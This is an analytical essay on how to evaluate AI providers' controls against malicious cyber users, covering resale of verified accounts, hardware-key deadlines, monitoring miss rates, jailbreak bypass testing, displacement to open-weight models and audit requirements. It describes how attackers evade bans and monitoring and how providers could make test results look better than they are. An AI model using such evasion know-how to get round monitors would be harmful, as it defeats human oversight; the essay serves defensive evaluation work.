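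An AI provider could measure its coverage by having an evaluator buy 60 accounts from several sellers, then checking which ones it had already flagged. If it had flagged 15, its coverage would be 25%. That figure is probably too low for malicious accounts as a whole, because sellers can't deliver accounts that the provider has already closed. Accounts that the evaluator leaves idle also won't test the monitoring of requests. The evaluator needs legal advice and the provider's consent, and shouldn't buy stolen keys, because paying for them would reward the theft.

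Buying access shows whether a seller really provides it, which researchers can't learn from advertised prices. Anthropic's September report describes a group that claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic credentials. A researcher who collected only advertisements would have mistaken this offer for a cheap way to use Claude.

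In *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas and colleagues bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and examined 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. Prices fell by 30–40% as sellers found cheaper sources of phone numbers, until Google penalised verifications from the phone carriers that sellers abused most. A provider could treat a similar fall in the price of verified AI accounts as an early warning that its identity check had become cheaper to beat.

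A price rise doesn't prove the opposite. The University of Cambridge's Online Trust and Safety Index, launched in 2025, tracks what it costs to verify fake accounts by text message on hundreds of platforms. Prices on Telegram and WhatsApp rose by more than 10% before national elections, most likely because more people wanted accounts. An identity check that became stricter in the same month might have got the credit. Evaluators need to look at how many accounts change hands as well:

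| Price | Accounts sold | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Fall | Accounts have become harder to supply |
| Rises | Rise | More people want them |
| Falls | Rise | Accounts have become easier to supply |
| Falls | Fall | Fewer people want them, perhaps because they use something else |

Price differences between countries call for the same care. In the Cambridge data, a verification cost about $5 in Japan and ten cents in the United Kingdom. This gap probably reflects the cost and regulation of SIM cards more than the platforms' own checks, which are often the same in both countries. None of the three studies priced accounts that had passed a document check and a review of the owner's security work, so their prices can't be used to estimate what an account in a trusted-access programme would cost.

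The advertised price also leaves out how long an account lasts. A better measure is

cost per account-day = price ÷ (share of accounts that work × average days they last).

If verified AI accounts sell for $200, half of them work, and the working ones last ten days on average, an account-day costs $40. A provider that cuts the average to four days raises that cost to $100, even if the price stays the same. The cost of an account-day can also fall while the price of an account rises. If sellers made their accounts last 40 days and doubled the price to $400, an account-day would cost only $20.

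Even a real rise in cost may not stop many attackers. Novices may give up at $100 a day, but the criminal who tried to reach Anthropic's pre-release model had earlier sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data, so the extra cost would hardly matter to him. Groups that steal their own keys don't buy from these sellers, so their access can't be measured from prices or test purchases.

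## Whether a control reduced access or moved attackers elsewhere

Suppose a provider requires customers to use hardware keys, and the account compromises it detects fall from 60 in one quarter to 30 in the next. The keys may have halved account theft, or the provider may have detected a smaller share of the thefts. To attribute the drop to the keys, an evaluator has to estimate how many compromises would have happened without them.

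### Why detected misuse can fall for other reasons

A control can change how much misuse a provider notices. When OpenAI launched Advanced Account Security, which it requires for individual Daybreak members, it said the setting shortens sessions and alerts the owner to each login. Owners who get these alerts may report thefts they would have missed before, so detected compromises could rise even if the setting prevents most thefts. If thieves switch from stealing passwords to copying sessions, which look more like the owner's own use, detected compromises could fall by more than actual compromises.

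The models behind the accounts also change, and better models give thieves more reason to steal an account. In August, Daybreak Blue gave its users reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November also on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that OpenAI's two Astra models broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a break-in was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). These results show how much the value of an account could change in a few months, but not what a thief could do with a stolen one, because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network.

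Providers also change several rules at once. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed identity check, but by November it was letting some applicants try again. Comparing August with November would therefore mix the effect of the hardware keys with the effect of the retries.

Finally, a control may deter attackers before they apply. If the 900 novices and 100 skilled applicants from the earlier example, with false accept rates of 2% and 32%, each apply once, they get 50 accounts, an overall rate of 5%. If a hardware-key rule then deters 600 of the novices, the remaining 400 applicants get 38 accounts. The rule cuts the number of accounts by 24%, but the false accept rate rises to 9.5% because a larger share of the remaining applicants are skilled.

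Providers can learn a little about deterrence by counting the people who abandon an application at each step. OpenAI, for example, could count those who stop at the account-security step. Most of them will probably be legitimate users who don't want to buy a security key, and the count leaves out attackers who read the requirements and never started.

### Four ways to estimate the effect

| Design | Comparison | What has to be true |
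|---|---|---|
| Randomised extra check | People who get the check by lottery and people who don't | Attackers can't move between the two groups |
| Staggered introduction | A group that gets the control now and one that gets it later or never | Both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way |
| Risk-score cut-off | People just above and just below the score that triggers the control | People can't choose which side they fall on, and nothing else changes at that score |
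| Before-and-after series | One group's rate before and after the control | The earlier trend would have continued |

Randomisation gives the strongest evidence because chance decides who gets the check. A provider could call the employers of a random half of its applicants, then compare how much harmful use comes from each half over the next six months. Each person and any linked accounts must stay in the same half, or a refused attacker could reapply and land in the other one. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, so this could happen often. The people who look for misuse should not know which half an account belongs to.

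The main difficulty is that compromises are rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12 to 6 compromises per 10,000 account-months, a provider needs about 39,000 account-months in each half of the comparison, or 6,500 accounts for six months. If the starting rate were 0.16 per 10,000, as in Microsoft's study of accounts with multi-factor authentication, detecting a halving would take almost three million account-months in each half, which a trusted-access programme may never reach.

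A provider that isn't willing to assign a check at random can estimate its effect using a risk-score cut-off. Suppose applicants who score 70 or more must have a live interview. Of 4,000 applicants who score 67 to 69, 20 later misuse an account, compared with 8 of the 4,000 who score 70 to 72. Applicants on either side of the cut-off are probably similar, so the interview seems to have cut misuse by about 60%. That estimate applies only to applicants near the cut-off. If unusually many applicants score exactly 69, some may have learned how to stay below it.

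A before-and-after series needs only one group but does the least to rule out coincidence. If monthly compromises had been falling by one each month and stood at 12 when the control began, a count of 9 three months later would only continue that trend. Even a sudden drop could come from a new model or a change in detection in the same month.

### A worked comparison of two tiers

With staggered introduction, the evaluator can use a method called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that got the control. In this invented example, a provider requires hardware keys in one tier but not in the other:

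| Compromises per 10,000 account-months | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered tier | 12 | 3 | −9 |
| Comparison tier | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| **Difference** | | | **−7** |

The compromise rate fell by 2 in the comparison tier, which did not have the keys, so the evaluator attributes only 7 of the covered tier's drop of 9 to them. The comparison tier's rate fell to 80% of its earlier level. If the covered tier's rate had done the same, it would have been 9.6. The actual rate of 3 is about 69% lower.

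Both figures are valid only if the two tiers would have followed the same trend without the keys. The evaluator can check whether the tiers followed the same trend in earlier months, but even if they did, they might not have continued to.

The result may also be due to chance. If each rate comes from 10,000 account-months, the table contains only 33 compromises, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a fall of 18 compromises per 10,000 account-months to a rise of 4. If each rate comes from 100,000 account-months, the interval runs from a fall of about 11 to a fall of about 3.

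Attackers who move into the comparison tier cause a different error, which more data won't fix. Suppose that 3 of the 8 compromises in the comparison tier are the work of thieves who gave up on the covered tier. Without them, the comparison tier would have fallen from 10 to 5, which suggests that the covered tier would have fallen from 12 to 7 even without keys. The keys therefore prevented 4 compromises in the covered tier, not 7. If the tiers are the same size, 3 of those 4 simply happened in the other tier:

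| | Without the keys | With the keys | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered tier | 7 | 3 | −4 |
| Comparison tier | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| **Both tiers** | **12** | **11** | **−1** |

The standard calculation gives 7 because it counts the 3 displaced compromises as a further success. An evaluator can reduce the risk of this error by adding a comparison group of accounts that the same thieves are unlikely to want, such as ordinary accounts without special cyber access. If compromises rise in the nearby tier but not among ordinary accounts, displacement is a likely explanation.

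The estimate can also be too low. OpenAI has let any ChatGPT user turn on Advanced Account Security since April, so some people in a comparison group will have chosen the same protection. Their accounts would also be compromised less often, and the evaluator would subtract part of the setting's real effect.

### OpenAI's passkey deadlines

OpenAI brought in its login rules for different groups at different times, which allows three comparisons:

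| Period in 2026 | Covered group | Comparison group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to August | Individuals using the most permissive models | Other individual members | Thieves want the covered accounts more |
| September | New individual members | Existing individual members, who had until 1 October | Thieves have had less time to attack new accounts |
| From October | All individual members | Members who have access through an organisation | Organisations already had other protections |

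The comparison with organisations is probably the most useful because it can run the longest. It would show whether a hardware key that OpenAI checks itself works better than a customer's assurance that its single sign-on resists phishing. Because organisations could give that assurance from June, the comparison wouldn't measure the effect of hardware keys against no protection. The evaluator should leave out organisations with Daybreak Red, because those that use GPT-6 Cyber through the API have also had to restrict their network addresses since November.

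Yubico announced that the hardware key mandate applied to all members of the programme, but OpenAI requires a key only from people who applied as individuals. Those people need one even if they belong to a Business or Team workspace, so sorting accounts by subscription plan would put some of them in the wrong group.

Members could also act before the deadline. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the September rule on 12 July, so members had at least seven weeks to get a key. Those who bought one early were probably more careful in other ways, so the evaluator should compare groups by when the rule applied to them, not by when each person registered a key. The evaluator should also exclude the weeks between the announcement and the deadline from both the before and after periods.

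Members who missed the deadline went back to standard access, and their removal can lower the measured compromise rate even if the keys do nothing. Suppose that 500 of 2,000 accounts belong to careless owners and have 24 compromises per 10,000 account-months, while the other 1,500 belong to careful owners and have 8. The overall rate is 12. If all the careless owners lose their access, the rate among the remaining accounts falls to 8. The evaluator should therefore list the members before the announcement and follow everyone on the list. Removing the 500 accounts does reduce what thieves can steal, but it also takes access away from legitimate users, so the provider should report the effect of removing them separately from the effect of the keys.

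Passkeys don't protect leaked API keys, so compromises through those keys are a useful comparison. If these compromises fell as much as those through stolen logins in the same accounts, something other than the passkeys probably caused much of the fall.

OpenAI's programme pages don't give monthly compromise counts for any of these groups, so outsiders can't make the comparisons. The August verification fault would also complicate them, because it made some individual Blue users lose access just before the September deadline.

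### Anthropic's 15 December deadline

Anthropic's stricter login and API-key rules for Defense Access take effect on 15 December 2026. Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant authentication, so it could serve as the comparison tier. If the number of stolen logins fell in Defense Access after that date but not in Red Team Access, the new login rule would be a plausible cause.

Both rules start on the same day, so the evaluator has to separate their effects by attack route. Changes in access through stolen logins would show the effect of the authentication rule, and changes in access through leaked keys would show the effect of the API-key rule. Red Team Access is a weaker comparison for leaked keys because Anthropic's help page is inconsistent about whether that tier allows API keys.

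The evaluator would also have little data from before the deadline, because the current tiers began only ten weeks earlier, on 6 October. If Defense Access had 5,000 accounts throughout that period and a rate of 12 compromises per 10,000 account-months, Anthropic would expect about 14 compromises, which is too few to tell whether the two tiers were following the same trend.

People also move between the tiers. Anthropic gives some Red Team applicants Defense Access while it reviews the rest of their application, and high demand has made those reviews take longer than its two-week target. The more experienced testers may therefore leave Defense Access during the study, which would change the mix of accounts in both tiers. Keeping each person in their original group avoids most of this problem.

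Anthropic could learn much more by enforcing the rules on a random half of Defense Access workspaces on 15 December and on the rest in February. The delay would leave some accounts with weaker protection for two months, but no weaker than they have now. Even then, a clear result would be hard to get because there may be few compromises. Combining results from several staggered deadlines, at more than one provider, could provide enough cases.

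### Measuring displacement

Attackers who lose access can move in three ways. They can reach the same model by another route, for example by buying resold access after a ban. They can go to another provider. They can also switch to another model, including an open-weight model that they run themselves.

As an invented example, suppose a stricter identity check removes 300 unblocked account-days from attackers' own verified accounts:

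| What happens to the 300 account-days | Account-days |
|---|---|
| Return through stolen or resold access to the same provider | 100 |
| Move to another provider | 80 |
| Move to an open-weight model | 60 |
| Disappear | 60 |

Effective access to this provider's models falls by 200 account-days, but attackers lose only 60 days of use in total. Their loss also depends on how good the replacement models are. If the other provider's model is just as good but a day on the open-weight model is worth only 40% as much, the loss is equivalent to 96 days. The 200-day figure is correct for the provider's own models, but a government that wants to know whether the public is safer needs a measure more like the 96-day figure.

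A provider can measure whether attackers found another way in by looking for banned users who return through new accounts. Suppose it bans 200 malicious users and, within 90 days, links new accounts to 50 of them through shared devices or payment methods. At least 25% have returned. To estimate how many returns it missed, the provider can have testers pose as banned users and sign up again with new details. If it links 60% of the testers to their old accounts, it can estimate that about 83 of the banned users, or 42%, returned. Real attackers may hide their identity better than testers do, in which case 42% is too low.

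Counting the people who return after a ban doesn't measure how much they then use the models. The resale network in Anthropic's distillation case replaced banned accounts with new ones, so a provider should compare the total use of each group of linked accounts before and after a ban. To measure moves between providers, a neutral party could compare their lists of banned users and record who was banned by one provider and later by another.

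Incident investigators are often the only people who can see that an attacker has moved to an open-weight model, because no provider monitors the model's use. A rise in the share of incidents involving such models wouldn't show that a control caused the move, since attackers might choose them because they have become better or cheaper. An attacker's own files would be better evidence if they showed a refusal or ban followed by a switch. The attacker in the South Korean bank intrusions used several models, but the published accounts don't show whether a restriction at one company led the attacker to use another company's model.

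### How far open-weight models can replace restricted ones

The possible benefit of restricting a model depends on how much better it is than the best model an attacker can download. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

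In AISI's tests on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier even when it came out, so it was probably more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks.

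The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models' own safeguards hardly affected the tests. An attacker who can use an open-weight model has little reason to pay a high price for a stolen account, unless the task needs a stronger model.

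Later results don't settle whether the gap is still closing. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released its weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives these results:

| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
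|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ExploitBench | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target program, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This doesn't prove that the gap between open and closed models has grown since July, because the tests Epoch combines differ from AISI's.

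If a lag of four to seven months also applied to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to a few customers on 5 November, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027. This projection is rough because AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April, and the Astra models have since gone further.

These results suggest that access controls matter most for difficult attacks. Restricting the best models does little to protect a small, weakly defended network because, according to the testers, Kimi K3 can already attack one on its own once it has initial access. Restricting them could do much more to protect a target that requires new exploits, since Kimi K3 never reached the highest level on ExploitBench.

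Access controls may also affect the size of the gap. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be weaker at hacking than at general tasks because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, and Anthropic's classifiers stop Claude from answering the most advanced offensive requests. If so, the classifiers helped keep those skills out of an open-weight model. But Moonshot is only alleged to have copied Claude, and it may simply have put less effort into cyber training. Comparing several models, some with strong evidence of copying and some without, would be a better test.

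### Does the delay help defenders?

Critics argue that access controls burden defenders while attackers switch to other models. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) say in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that controls become less effective once similar models are widely available. Restricted models can also leak, or other developers can reproduce them. Many criminals don't need the best model, because an AI agent that can cheaply attack thousands of targets is profitable even if it rarely succeeds.

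Access controls burden defenders, but a determined criminal may avoid them by downloading an open-weight model. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and an individual member who loses all their keys and recovery keys may permanently lose the account. A penetration-testing firm that qualifies for Red Team Access may wait more than two weeks for it.

However, Zhuo and colleagues don't want to give everyone unrestricted hacking tools. They propose that defenders build strong offensive agents, keep them inside audited test networks and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend. Someone would still have to decide who may use the offensive agents and check what those users do with them. Zhuo and colleagues therefore disagree with the providers partly about whether access controls are enough, not only about whether to have them.

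Supporters argue that even a temporary advantage is valuable. OpenAI says it wants trusted defenders to have frontier models before attackers use offensive AI at scale, and AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. How much that time is worth depends on how quickly defenders use it. Suppose they start with 1,000 unrepaired flaws and, each month, fix 15% of those that remain if they have reduced refusals, or 5% if they don't:

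| Time before attackers get a similar model | Fixed with reduced refusals | Fixed with standard safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 478 | 185 |
| Seven months | 679 | 302 |

In this example, defenders fix more in four months with reduced refusals than in seven months without them. A stricter control that gains three months but shuts out most defenders could therefore leave more flaws for attackers to exploit. Waiting for approval also shortens the time defenders have, because the lag starts when the model comes out, not when they get access.

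Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to find and address vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Organisations that manage this could make good use of a lead of several months over attackers. A lead would not help with old systems that can't be patched, which the centre advises taking offline.

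Critics and supporters would expect different answers to questions that researchers can study:

| Question | Critics would expect | Supporters would expect |
|---|---|---|
| What do attackers do after a refusal or ban? | Most soon resume the same work elsewhere | Many stop, or lose weeks or months |
| How much do they achieve with an open-weight model? | Nearly as much as before | Much less, at least against well-defended targets |
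| What do defenders fix during the delay? | Little, because the controls slow them down | Many of the flaws that attackers would have used |

Returning users and incident records can help answer the first question. To answer the second, researchers could randomly assign testers of similar skill to a restricted model or the best open-weight one, and give them all the same tasks and time. The tasks should include both weakly and strongly defended targets, because the critics could be right about one kind and the supporters about the other.

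Researchers could use the backlog in Anthropic's Red Team reviews to help answer the third question. Some qualified firms will get access weeks before others, so researchers could compare how many serious flaws each group finds and how soon the affected software is patched. The comparison would be fair only if the order of approval depended little on a firm's ability. Firms with better evidence are probably approved sooner, so Anthropic would get a more reliable answer by reviewing equally well-documented applications in random order.

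## The records an auditor would need

Providers hold almost all the data behind the estimates in the earlier sections, so an outsider needs access to that data to check the estimates. The provider also has to keep the right records from the start, because an auditor usually can't recover a deleted session or a link that was never recorded between two applications from the same person.

### A data specification

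The table lists what an auditor should ask for. The provider and the auditor should agree on the last column before they collect any data, so the provider can't explain away a bad result.

| Quantity | Records | Denominator | Sampling rule | Result that counts against the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False accept rate | Test applications and outcomes; real applications, with retries linked to one person | Test applications that the provider should refuse | A fixed number of each kind, submitted without warning reviewers | Rate above the agreed limit |
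| False reject rate | Applications from volunteers known to be legitimate; appeals and outcomes | Legitimate applicants | Extra volunteers from groups at high risk of refusal | Reviewers refuse legitimate applicants almost as often as bad ones |
| Account compromise | Logins, sessions on new devices, recovery attempts, customers' reports | Account-months | Every report, plus a random sample of new-device sessions | Rate no lower than in similar accounts without the control |
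| API key exposure | Each key's creation, last-use and revocation dates; attempts to use decoy keys | Key-months | All keys; decoys planted on random dates | Keys work after they should have expired, or thieves try decoys well before then |
| Miss rate | Risk scores, flags, actions and reviewers' labels, including labels for unflagged sessions | Estimated harmful sessions, caught and missed | Random within each band of risk scores, including the lowest | Rate above the agreed limit |
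| Bypass rate | Testers' complete projects, with hours, attempts and results | Projects attempted | Tasks that outsiders choose after the provider has fixed its settings | Testers finish more harmful projects than the agreed limit allows |
| Share of attackers caught | Outside reports, with the dates of each report and of the provider's own first flag | Attackers whose accounts investigators traced | Every incident on a complete list | The provider usually learns of attackers from outsiders |
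| Dwell time and returns | First harmful use, blocks, bans and later linked accounts | Groups of linked accounts | All bans in a period, followed for at least 90 days | A group's total use soon recovers after a ban |
| Effect of a new control | The date each rule reached each account; monthly incidents | Account-months in each group | Everyone who was a member before the announcement | Incidents fall just as much without the control |

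An agreed limit still leaves room for an unclear result. Suppose a provider claims that it accepts fewer than 5% of forged documents, and an auditor tests the claim:

| Forgeries submitted | Accepted | 95% bound on the true rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | At most 3.9% | Supports the claim |
| 100 | 2 | At most 6.2% | Too few tests to tell |
| 100 | 10 | At least 5.5% | Contradicts the claim |

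The provider accepted 2% of the forgeries in each of the first two tests, but only the larger test supports its claim. The auditor should report the smaller test's result as inconclusive, not as a pass.

Each record also needs context, which for an application includes the version of the check the applicant faced. For example, Anthropic is moving existing Project Glasswing members into Specialized Access without requiring them to go through approval again for current models. Test applications would measure today's check, which may differ from the one those members passed.

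The auditor needs to know which safeguards applied to each request. In OpenAI's Responses API, customers choose the access level for each request, and requests that omit the setting get standard safeguards. OpenAI could therefore calculate separate miss rates for standard and reduced safeguards, even when one customer sends both kinds of request.

An auditor would need a record of what caused each refusal. OpenAI warns customers that a refusal can result from an old credential or a set-up mistake as well as from its policy. If its logs don't separate these causes, a count of refusals will include those given to defenders who used the wrong API key.

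### How a provider could look good without being safer

A provider can improve its test results by choosing the test after it has tuned the controls. Suppose 20 of 100 known jailbreaks get past its monitoring, and it then trains a classifier on those 20. If it repeats the test, it may find a bypass rate of 0%, even though 15 of 100 new jailbreaks would still work. An outside tester can prevent this by giving the provider half of the jailbreaks for tuning its controls and keeping the rest for the final test. The half the tester keeps should include techniques that don't appear in the other half.

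A narrow definition of misuse can have a larger effect on the reported miss rate. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful sessions in a month. In 300 of them, users ask for complete exploits, and monitoring misses 15. In the other 700, they ask for help with scouting targets, repairing malware or small parts of an attack, and monitoring misses 350. If the provider counts only requests for complete exploits, it can report a miss rate of 5%, even though monitoring missed 36.5% of all harmful sessions.

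Definitions can also change without any intent to mislead. If a provider starts allowing more kinds of work in a verified tier, some sessions stop counting as misuse, and the miss rate may fall even though users' behavior hasn't changed. The provider should write down its definitions before the study and publish results for each category. Outside reviewers should label some of the sessions themselves.

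Fixed definitions will become outdated because attackers find new uses for each generation of models. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* makes the similar point that AI systems in general are changing faster than the methods for auditing them. When a provider has to change a definition, it can apply the old and new versions to the same sample once to show how much of the change in the miss rate comes from the wording.

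Counting bans by account rewards a provider for catching large networks. Suppose it bans 5,380 accounts that belong to one company and 20 that belong to separate criminals, but misses another 20 criminals with one account each. It has caught 99.6% of the malicious accounts but only 51% of the malicious actors. Reporting groups of linked accounts alongside single accounts would fix this.

A provider can also run many tests and publish only the favorable results. Suppose a control does nothing, but each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. If the provider runs 20 independent tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one will make the control look useful. Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering trials before they begin. A provider could likewise register each test with an outside body, then report the result or explain why it stopped the test. Its contracts with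 outside testers should let them publish failures, redacting only details that would help an attacker.

Providers have good reason to withhold detection rules, working jailbreaks and perhaps the results for a very small group of customers, because publishing them could show criminals where to attack. That concern is a weaker reason to withhold a yearly miss rate for a whole tier, since an attacker who learns that monitoring misses 17% of harmful sessions still doesn't know which sessions it misses. A provider could delay publication until it has fixed the worst weaknesses, as long as it commits to a date beforehand.

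### What the companies have published

OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed instructions for joining their trusted-access programmes, but their main programme pages don't list how many people applied, how many were refused or how many approved accounts attackers took over.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives totals for its whole service. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans. It bans accounts for reasons that include breaches of its terms of service and use from unsupported regions, and it doesn't say how many of these bans were for cyber misuse. Anthropic's study of cyber misuse covered 832 accounts over a full year, equal to less than 0.06% of this half-year total. The total could therefore rise or fall by hundreds of thousands without any change in the number of hackers Anthropic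 catches.

Anthropic overturned about 3.3% of the bans that users appealed, which amounted to 0.12% of all bans. If the appealed bans were typical and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, it wrongly banned about 47,000 accounts. That estimate would be too high if people with a good case were more likely to appeal, as they probably are, and too low if reviewers rejected valid appeals. An auditor could improve the estimate by reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

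The next table compares these totals with other disclosures from the three companies.

| Disclosure | What readers can learn | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ban and appeal totals | It reversed about 1,700 bans | Reasons for bans, and links between accounts |
| Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts | What some known attackers did with Claude | An estimate of the attackers it missed |
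| Anthropic's outside tests of Fable 5.1 | What testers achieved with a stated amount of effort | The miss rate in real traffic |
| OpenAI's monitoring tests for GPT-5.6 | The share of chosen harmful examples it flagged | A random sample of unflagged sessions |
| OpenAI's notice about its August verification fault | Its identity check failed at least once | The number of accounts affected, and how many holders later passed |
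| Google's 2019 study of login challenges | How well the challenges protected ordinary Google accounts | The same data for AI accounts and API keys |
| Google's AI threat reports | How selected attackers used AI | The number of attackers caught and missed |

Of these, the login study comes closest to what an auditor needs, because it measures protection in real use. It also shows that a company can publish such results without identifying the victims.

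AI companies' safety frameworks, the policies in which they explain how they manage catastrophic risks, don't fill these gaps. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 21% in the part that covers safeguards, such as information security, usage monitoring and evidence that these measures work. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

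Companies often left themselves discretion with phrases such as "may consider". Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague commitments make it hard to judge whether a company's planned safeguards are adequate or whether it has kept its promises. A company that took the best practice from each of its competitors would score 54%, so companies could make much of the improvement without inventing new methods.

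The scores measure only what companies wrote in their frameworks. A company may have strong controls that it left out, or may fail to follow a detailed framework. The evaluation dates from 2025, before OpenAI launched Daybreak and Anthropic introduced its three tiers.

Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each capability threshold with a safeguard threshold. For example, a company could commit not to release a model that builds working exploits unless its offensive tier has a false accept rate below 2% and a miss rate below 10%. An auditor could use the records in the audit table to check whether the company had met those limits.

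### Audits and privacy

An auditor wants providers to keep detailed records, but customers have good reasons to want them deleted. A penetration tester's conversations may describe unfixed flaws in a client's network, and the client may never have agreed to let outsiders read them. Some organisations therefore use zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers.

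OpenAI approves zero data retention separately for each API organisation and type of API request, so it may store some of a customer's traffic but not the rest. An auditor needs the retention status of each request, because classifying whole customers as "stored" or "not stored" would misstate how much traffic is stored. A thief using a key stolen from a customer with zero data retention may get the same privacy as the customer.

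OpenAI generally requires API projects with zero data retention to use Private Safety Processing, but its onboarding page doesn't explain what that process checks. An auditor would need to know whether the process leaves any record, such as a count of flagged requests, after the text is gone.

The customer-held logs that Anthropic plans to allow would solve part of the problem, but a malicious customer or a thief with administrator access could delete or alter them. To detect this, Anthropic could store a hash of each session, a short code calculated from the session's text. Editing the text would produce a different hash. After the study period, the auditor would choose sessions at random, ask the customer for their logs, and check whether any were missing or no longer matched the stored hashes.

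Even a few missing logs would create a lot of uncertainty about how many sessions were harmful. In the earlier monitoring example, about 2,400 of ten million sessions were harmful, or 0.024%. If an auditor asks for 1,000 sessions and the customer can't produce 40, the missing share is 4%, more than 160 times the harmful share. Most of the 40 are probably missing because of innocent technical failures, but the auditor shouldn't count them as harmless.

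Cloud platforms create further gaps. Without human review on Amazon Bedrock, an auditor could count the safety flags but couldn't tell how many were right. On Google Cloud, customers turn on data sharing separately for each model and location, so the auditor should compare Google's usage records with the data Anthropic received.

Identity documents are risky to keep because criminals could use stolen passports and selfies to apply for accounts elsewhere. But if a provider deletes everything after its decision, nobody can check whether it accepted forgeries. A provider could compromise by keeping the images for a random 500 of 10,000 approved applicants, with their consent. A leak would then expose only 5% of approved applicants. If an auditor re-examined all 500 and found no forgeries, the upper bound on the share of approvals based on forgeries would be 0.6%. People who refuse consent may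 differ from those who give it, so the provider should report how many refused.

For everyone else, the provider could keep the decision, the type of document, the version of the check and a code calculated from the document number with a secret key. The same document always produces the same code, so the provider could spot repeat applications. A thief who copied the codes couldn't work out the document numbers without the key. After an attack, the provider couldn't re-examine most documents, but it could still tell which version of the check had approved them.

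Auditors don't always need to see personal data. For key ages or repeat applications, the provider can run the auditor's calculations and hand over only the totals. Small totals can still identify people. Very few organisations have access to tiers such as Specialized, so a single compromise in one month might reveal which customer was affected. The provider could combine several months or tiers before publishing the totals.

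Totals are less useful for measuring the miss rate, because the auditor has to trust the provider's judgement of which sessions were harmful. A secure environment would let the auditor read a sample of sessions on the provider's systems and take away only the results. OpenAI has agreed to something similar for research on its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that outside evaluators will get access to internal resources that can include monitoring systems, training data and technical documentation. Such access could extend to customer records if privacy agreements allowed it, but it wouldn't recover data that nobody kept.

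### Who could require an audit

Illinois's SB 315 has the strongest audit requirement of the laws and commitments considered here. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to disclose their safety practices but don't require annual outside audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls independent verification the Illinois law's main addition to those earlier laws.

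The audits begin in 2028 and apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need. The company may require them to work on its premises and restrict copying, so the law already allows for a kind of secure environment. The company can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and it must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

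However, the law probably covers few of the controls on malicious cyber users. The audit checks whether a company meets the law's requirements for its safety framework, which deals with catastrophic risks. The risk of a cyberattack counts as catastrophic only if a model would act without meaningful human oversight, in a single incident that contributes to more than $1 billion in damage or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. That definition excludes a criminal who asks a model for an exploit and then carries out the attack himself, but it might include one who leaves an AI agent to attack a power grid on its own.

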